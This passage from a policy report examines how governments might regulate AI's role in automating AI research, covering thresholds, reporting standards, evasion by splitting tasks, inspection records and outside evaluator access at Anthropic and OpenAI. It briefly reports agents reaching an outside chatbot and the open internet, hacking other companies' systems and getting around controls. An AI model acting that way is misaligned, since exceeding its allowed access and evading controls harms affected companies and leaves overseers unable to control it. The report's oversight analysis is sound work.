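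IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. With advice from companies and outside evaluators, the centre would write guidelines covering the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, how companies should divide resources between capabilities and safety, and which paths of capabilities research are less risky. The centre would therefore have to choose between measures such as speed and human direction. It would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which is the same problem that makes the computing shares hard to enforce. "Risky activity" is a better target than "major role" because it refers to the harm rather than the amount of help, but so far it is no better defined.

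### Reporting in place of prohibition

A vague term causes fewer problems in a rule that only requires companies to report. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want a federal task force to write a transparency standard for how companies hand over research to AI. Companies would report directly to the government, through published safety documents, or both, and outsiders or government assessors would check the reports.

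Under the standard, a company would report the automation level, from AL0 to AL5, for each category of task, and how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. It would also list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting large training runs, deploying models internally and shutting agents down, and would have to describe any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Nobody would need to judge how major a contribution is, since a decision is either on the list or not. But the company would choose which decisions to list. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, without saying which.

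Another measure is how long people take to deal with a problem, which is the total time from an agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another 2.5 hours. This measure shows whether people can still intervene in time. It doesn't track how much research AI does, but a regulator may care less about that.

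California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Existing laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, including risk from models they use only internally. IFP notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could help an employee who reasonably believes that automated research has created a catastrophic danger.

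Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

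"Materially" is very close to "major", and a lawyer could argue about whether a faster kernel meets either standard. "When unprompted" is also unclear, because a person nearly always gives an agent some instruction. But a company that is unsure can file a report and keep working.

### The terms that replace "major"

These rules don't require an inspector to grade every contribution, but someone would have to define their terms. The table lists those terms and shows how each rule would treat the smallest and largest of the five examples.

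| Rule | Typo correction in (a) | Overnight experiments in (e) | Terms to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power | Allowed | Allowed within the share for research | "Capabilities research", "safety research" |
| Nine-month delay | Allowed with an old model | Allowed with an old model | "New model", "AI research" |
| Ban on the leader's top model | Allowed with any other model | Allowed with any other model | "Top-ranked", "frontier" |
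| Draft treaty | Allowed in legal research | Probably illegal for a general model | "More capable general models" |
| Ban on superintelligence | Allowed outside the pause | Depends on what the pause covers | "Superintelligence", "advanced AI development" |
| Conditional pacing | Allowed | Allowed until a threshold applies | "Risky activity" |
| Reporting | Allowed | Allowed, and reported as AL4 | "Task", "materially accelerate" |

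Some of these terms are much easier to apply than "major". A company can look up a model's age or the number of operations in a training run, and two inspectors with the same records should get the same answer. But neither figure shows how much a model contributes to research, so a nine-month delay applies equally to a typo fix and a redesign. "Capabilities research" is more closely tied to the danger, but it leads to the same kind of argument as "major". It is also hard to avoid, because the computing shares, the draft treaty and IFP's guidelines all rely on some version of it.

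A rule based on the type of project would at least leave fewer decisions to dispute. An inspector can decide once, before a project starts, whether it is capabilities research, and that decision covers every script, bug fix and experiment in it. To decide whether AI's role is major, the inspector has to look at the work again each time an agent does something new.

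## What goes wrong when the line is too strict, too weak or evaded

A government that wants to regulate AI's role in research must still set a threshold. In 2024 Rushing predicted that any line between major and minor contributions would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. The five running examples allow a rough test of that prediction.

The table covers four plausible thresholds that a regulator could choose. The first lets AI write at most 25% of a company's code, and in this example the company is already at the limit. The second forbids any single use of AI that makes the development of new models more than 1.1 times as fast. The third lets AI work only up to AL3, the level at which a person still makes the decisions. The fourth requires a person to accept each result before the company uses it. In the table, a threshold is "too strict" if it forbids something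 harmless, and "too weak" if it allows something that could add to the dangers of speed, lost oversight or inherited flaws.

| Example | Amount: 25% of code | Speed-up: 1.1 times per use | Direction: up to AL3 | Approval: a person accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Typo correction | Forbidden (too strict) | Allowed | Allowed on request; forbidden if an agent does it unasked (too strict) | Allowed |
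| (b) Search function | Forbidden (too strict) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| (c) Averaging bug | Allowed, because a person types the fix | Nobody knows on the day | Allowed on request; unclear if the model noticed it unasked | Allowed |
| (d) Faster kernel | Forbidden (too strict for one kernel) | Allowed (too weak if there are many) | Forbidden (too strict for one kernel) | Allowed (too weak if nobody can follow the code) |
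| (e) Overnight experiments | Allowed, because the agent merges no code (too weak) | Allowed until the results are in (too weak) | Forbidden | Allowed (too weak if the researcher reads only a summary) |

The limit on code is both too strict and too weak, which is worse than Rushing predicted. Changing the percentage would not fix this. Even a 1% cap would let the overnight agent run, because it merges nothing before morning, and a cap high enough to allow the typo correction would restrict very little.

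The speed-up threshold at least lets the regulator reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lowering it to 1.05 would catch the kernel, but that would mean forbidding a modest improvement that does little harm by itself. Approval never blocks harmless work, but it lets through both of the harder cases. Only the direction threshold stops the overnight experiments, and a regulator could correct that threshold's mistakes about spelling and kernels by exempting low-level tasks. The direction threshold's main weakness, which the table doesn't show, is that AI can speed up research enormously while people go on directing it.

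### The costs of a strict line

The best-documented harm from too strict a line is the loss of routine tools. OpenAI's researchers valued their coding agents at 40% of their team's headcount, and METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI even for a trial. These findings don't measure the harm from a ban exactly, but they suggest it would be large.

A strict line would also catch safety research, since testing and monitoring models are part of AI research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, free use of its models during the autumn assessment, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. A badly drafted ban could stop inspectors from using AI when they check whether a company has complied.

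It is less clear that a ban would hurt safety research more than other AI research. Chan and colleagues think safety work may be harder to accelerate than capabilities work because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. If they are right, capabilities researchers would lose more from a ban, and safety research might gain ground relative to capabilities research. The agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem in April are evidence against this view, though that problem came with a score that made progress measurable. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, so neither position has much evidence behind it yet.

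The claim that research would move elsewhere also rests on argument rather than evidence, since no country has a rule of this kind. Competition between developers makes it plausible. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as a way to remove information that could accelerate other developers, so the company evidently expects rivals to use what they learn. A few researchers can move abroad much more easily than a data centre can, so a national ban would probably displace small experiments first and the largest training runs last. For a related reason, IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the US lead and give the government more time to manage the risks.

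IFP also warns that waiting too long could lead to overly strict rules. If serious harm appears before the government has a plan, public pressure could produce a crude measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research, but it would also take away computing power that people could use for everything else.

### The costs of a weak line

Anthropic's internal threshold is the closest thing to a real test of a weak line. In August 2026 the company publicly put AI's acceleration of research below a factor of 2, although its private estimate was very close to 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already. Anthropic said the same a few days later, based partly on expected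 models.

For about three months, anyone who read only the public report would have been more reassured than the evidence justified. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The episode is good evidence that a threshold can give false assurance, but not that this one failed to prevent a catastrophe.

A rule can also be weak because it applies too late. Many AI laws and company policies apply when a company releases a model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues point out that frontier developers use new models internally first, and that some recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. A rule tied to release would miss a model that a company used for research but never released.

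Certificates can also mislead because a company could pass an audit without anyone asking how much of its research AI directs. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the certificates cover model development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors for this standard check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand their work.

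Some people also fear that a weak law would use up the political will for a better one. It could just as easily give an agency its first inspectors and first reliable records. Nobody has evidence either way for this kind of law.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long debated whether laws should be precise rules, such as "no faster than 100 km/h", or less precise standards, such as "no driving at an unreasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

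Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answers in advance. Standards cost more to use. Everyone who wants to obey one has to predict what a court would decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and then the court has to decide it. A rule is therefore the cheaper choice when:

number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a rule about AI research costs $20 million more to write than a standard but saves $500 in legal advice per decision. The savings would cover the extra cost after 40,000 decisions. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, so if each did one task a day that raised a legal question, they would reach 40,000 decisions in less than two days. A standard is cheaper for rare or varied conduct, because lawmakers writing a rule would spend money on situations that never arise.

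These decisions come up often, which is a strong argument for a rule. The speed of change favors a standard, mainly because a rule causes mistakes once it is out of date, as a 25% cap from 2024 would be today. Under a standard, a court could interpret "major" in light of current practice. The cost of redrafting is a weaker reason, since rewriting the hypothetical rule every six months would cost $40 million a year, which is little for an industry of this size.

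Heavy penalties are another reason to prefer a rule to a standard. The bill from Sanders and Casar would allow up to 20 years in prison, and a researcher facing that would want to know beforehand whether an experiment was legal. Under a standard, cautious researchers would give up a lot of lawful work. A court also decides after the work is done, when an agent may already have passed a flaw to the next model. A judge can then punish the company but can't easily undo the damage.

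Rules cause trouble partly because lawmakers often write crude ones. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is set. The 25% cap forbids correcting a typo because the cap is simple, not because lawmakers fixed the number in advance. A longer rule could exempt spelling corrections, log messages and short functions that a person has read. It would fit the risk better, but it would take longer to learn and have more clauses that could go out of date.

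### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Rushing's prediction was one person's judgement, but many researchers have similar doubts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if somebody crosses it, a definition that covers more than bans.

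The participants disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear well, but nobody can measure it. Regulators could use a benchmark score instead, but a harmless model might exceed it and a dangerous one might stay below it.

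Another participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now estimate their own gain at about 12 times, yet METR thinks the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. A red line at a tenfold gain would already have triggered a big response if the regulator relied on staff surveys, but would still be far off if it measured how fast the models were improving.

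This drift weakens a red line but doesn't make it useless. Speed limits save lives even though they are only loosely related to the danger of a particular drive. A former frontier researcher in the study called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude limit is at least hard to argue with.

Other participants worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier developer expected that getting people to verify they were following the rules would be a nightmare. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to have any effect. One thought AI might automate research without much consequence, which would make any fixed threshold look "pretty silly" afterwards.

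Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before anyone asked about it. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on automation and more information about how companies use their models internally.

The study is more useful as a collection of objections than as a measure of how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. The first author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Even the main count is uncertain. In the abstract, Field and colleagues report that 20 participants regarded automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but Bodkin and colleagues used a chart in the same paper to count 14 who ranked it as serious or primary.

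### Ways around the line

No such law exists yet, so the evidence on evasion comes from how AI research works and from other kinds of law. The simplest way to evade the line is to split a large task into small ones. Suppose the limit is a speedup of 1.1 times, and an inspector compares each tool separately with a project that uses no AI. Ten tools that each save 8% of the original hours would all pass, but together they would make the project five times as fast.

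American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. But prosecutors have to show that the customer split the deposit for that purpose. A company's reason for splitting a major AI contribution into small changes would be hard to show, because agents routinely divide large tasks and hand the parts to other agents. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so an inspector would not have to show why the work was split. The inspector could trace the small changes back to the request that started them. A company could respond by making several narrower requests, though it would then have to do more of the planning itself.

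Relabelling research as product work would be harder to stop, because an AI company's product is an AI model. If a company trains its coding agent to fix customers' bugs faster, its own researchers can use the improved agent the next day. The faster kernel in example (d) might reduce the cost of answering customers' questions and also shorten the next training run. One interviewee expected companies to train a powerful model, keep it internal and use it to teach cheaper models that they would sell. Companies could then record the powerful model in their accounts as an ordinary cost of product development.

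An inspector could ignore the label and check where the work ended up, for instance whether the kernel's code is now part of the training program. This would catch the kernel, but only after the company had started using it.

A company could also avoid a rule that covers only the AI it builds by renting an agent from a competitor. The competitor would hold the agent's logs but might not know what the experiments were for, while the company would know their purpose but might keep only the results. The company could instead hire a contractor that is too small for the law to cover or is in another country. If the contractor runs a model with downloadable weights on its own chips, no provider has a record of the work.

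Lawmakers could close most of these gaps domestically by applying the rule to anyone who uses AI to improve a frontier model, whoever owns the AI, and by requiring contractors to hand over their logs. Contractors abroad would remain a problem without an international agreement.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector would rely mainly on version histories, agent logs, computing records and interviews with staff. One of these alone would rarely be enough. A version history records every change to the shared code, including its date and who submitted and approved it. In example (e), it would contain nothing about the overnight experiments until somebody merged a recommended change.

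The agent's log would show the researcher's request, the agent's reasoning and how it chose each of the 60 experiments, including dead ends that a human researcher might not record. The computing records would show 60 short training runs, the chips they used and how long they took. These records would not show whether a person or the agent planned the runs, but they could reveal a run that somebody had left out of the other records. An interview could establish who chose the question and whether the researcher understood the answer.

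The records are most useful together. A training run with neither an agent log nor a named researcher would be a good reason to ask questions, as would a major change in direction that nobody remembers approving.

Agents on one Anthropic platform alone produce at least 50 million transcripts a week, so no inspector could read everything. Inspectors would need to read a sample and use AI to search the rest. The company would also have to store the logs where its agents can't alter them, since agents have got around other controls. Some decisions leave no trace, such as when two researchers agree on an idea over lunch and one of them then types it as an instruction.

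### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have begun to let outsiders see some of this material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything relevant to them, so it lets evaluators see more than the public can and report their conclusions.

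NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public but may not reveal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

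Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits even to METR. The restriction on architecture would be a serious problem for an inspector, because the agent in example (e) recommends changes to a model's design. An inspector with the same access as METR could learn that the agent had made three recommendations, but not necessarily what they were.

METR needed only a small team for a separate project assessing acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That was enough to produce an estimate that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish largely accepted. But he conceded, ETV Bharat reports, that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

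OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks is to measure how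 much of OpenAI's research is done by AI.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, doesn't think the programme provides it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees on a list OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people to the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

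Under another restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. This is a useful protection, but it would be a weak basis for enforcing a law, since an employee's most valuable statement may be one the company doesn't want to confirm.

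The companies also choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after their leaders had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than independence, since these evaluators receive information only by agreement and a government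 inspector would need a legal right to it.

### When vague laws work

Many laws have vague boundaries and work well enough. American companies must disclose "material" information to investors, though no single number defines that term. Most cases are clear, the regulator publishes guidance, and each court decision makes the next similar case easier to predict. A standard can gradually become more like a rule this way, without anyone foreseeing every case at the start.

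A law on AI research could begin with equally clear cases. It could permit AI to fix typos and write short functions that a person has read, and forbid an agent to choose its own research question and train its successor without anyone's approval. An agency could then publish examples of cases between these extremes and revise them as the technology changed. This approach, which Rushing didn't consider, is a good reply to the claim that every such line must fail.

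It works best, though, when most conduct is close to one of the clear cases. Most drivers, for example, are nowhere near reckless. But nearly all the research measured at Anthropic in August 2026 fell in the disputed middle, where people and AI both did a substantial part of the work.

The middle also changes quickly. The share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. An agency that took a year to revise its examples would always be describing an earlier way of working. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly so it can advise officials and companies directly. A faster agency would help, but it would still depend on facts the companies supply. It would also struggle to publish useful examples, because companies often want to redact the details that make a case instructive.

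An agency could reduce these problems by answering questions in advance. A company with an unclear project, such as a month of experiments like those in example (e), would describe it before starting and get a confidential answer within a few weeks. If the agency approved, the company could rely on that approval later. Prison sentences would apply only to the clearest violations, and a company that misjudged an unclear case would be ordered to stop or to report more. A law that banned every "major" contribution and punished all violations heavily would gain much less from published examples, since most frontier research would still carry the risk of prosecution while companies waited for the first court decisions.
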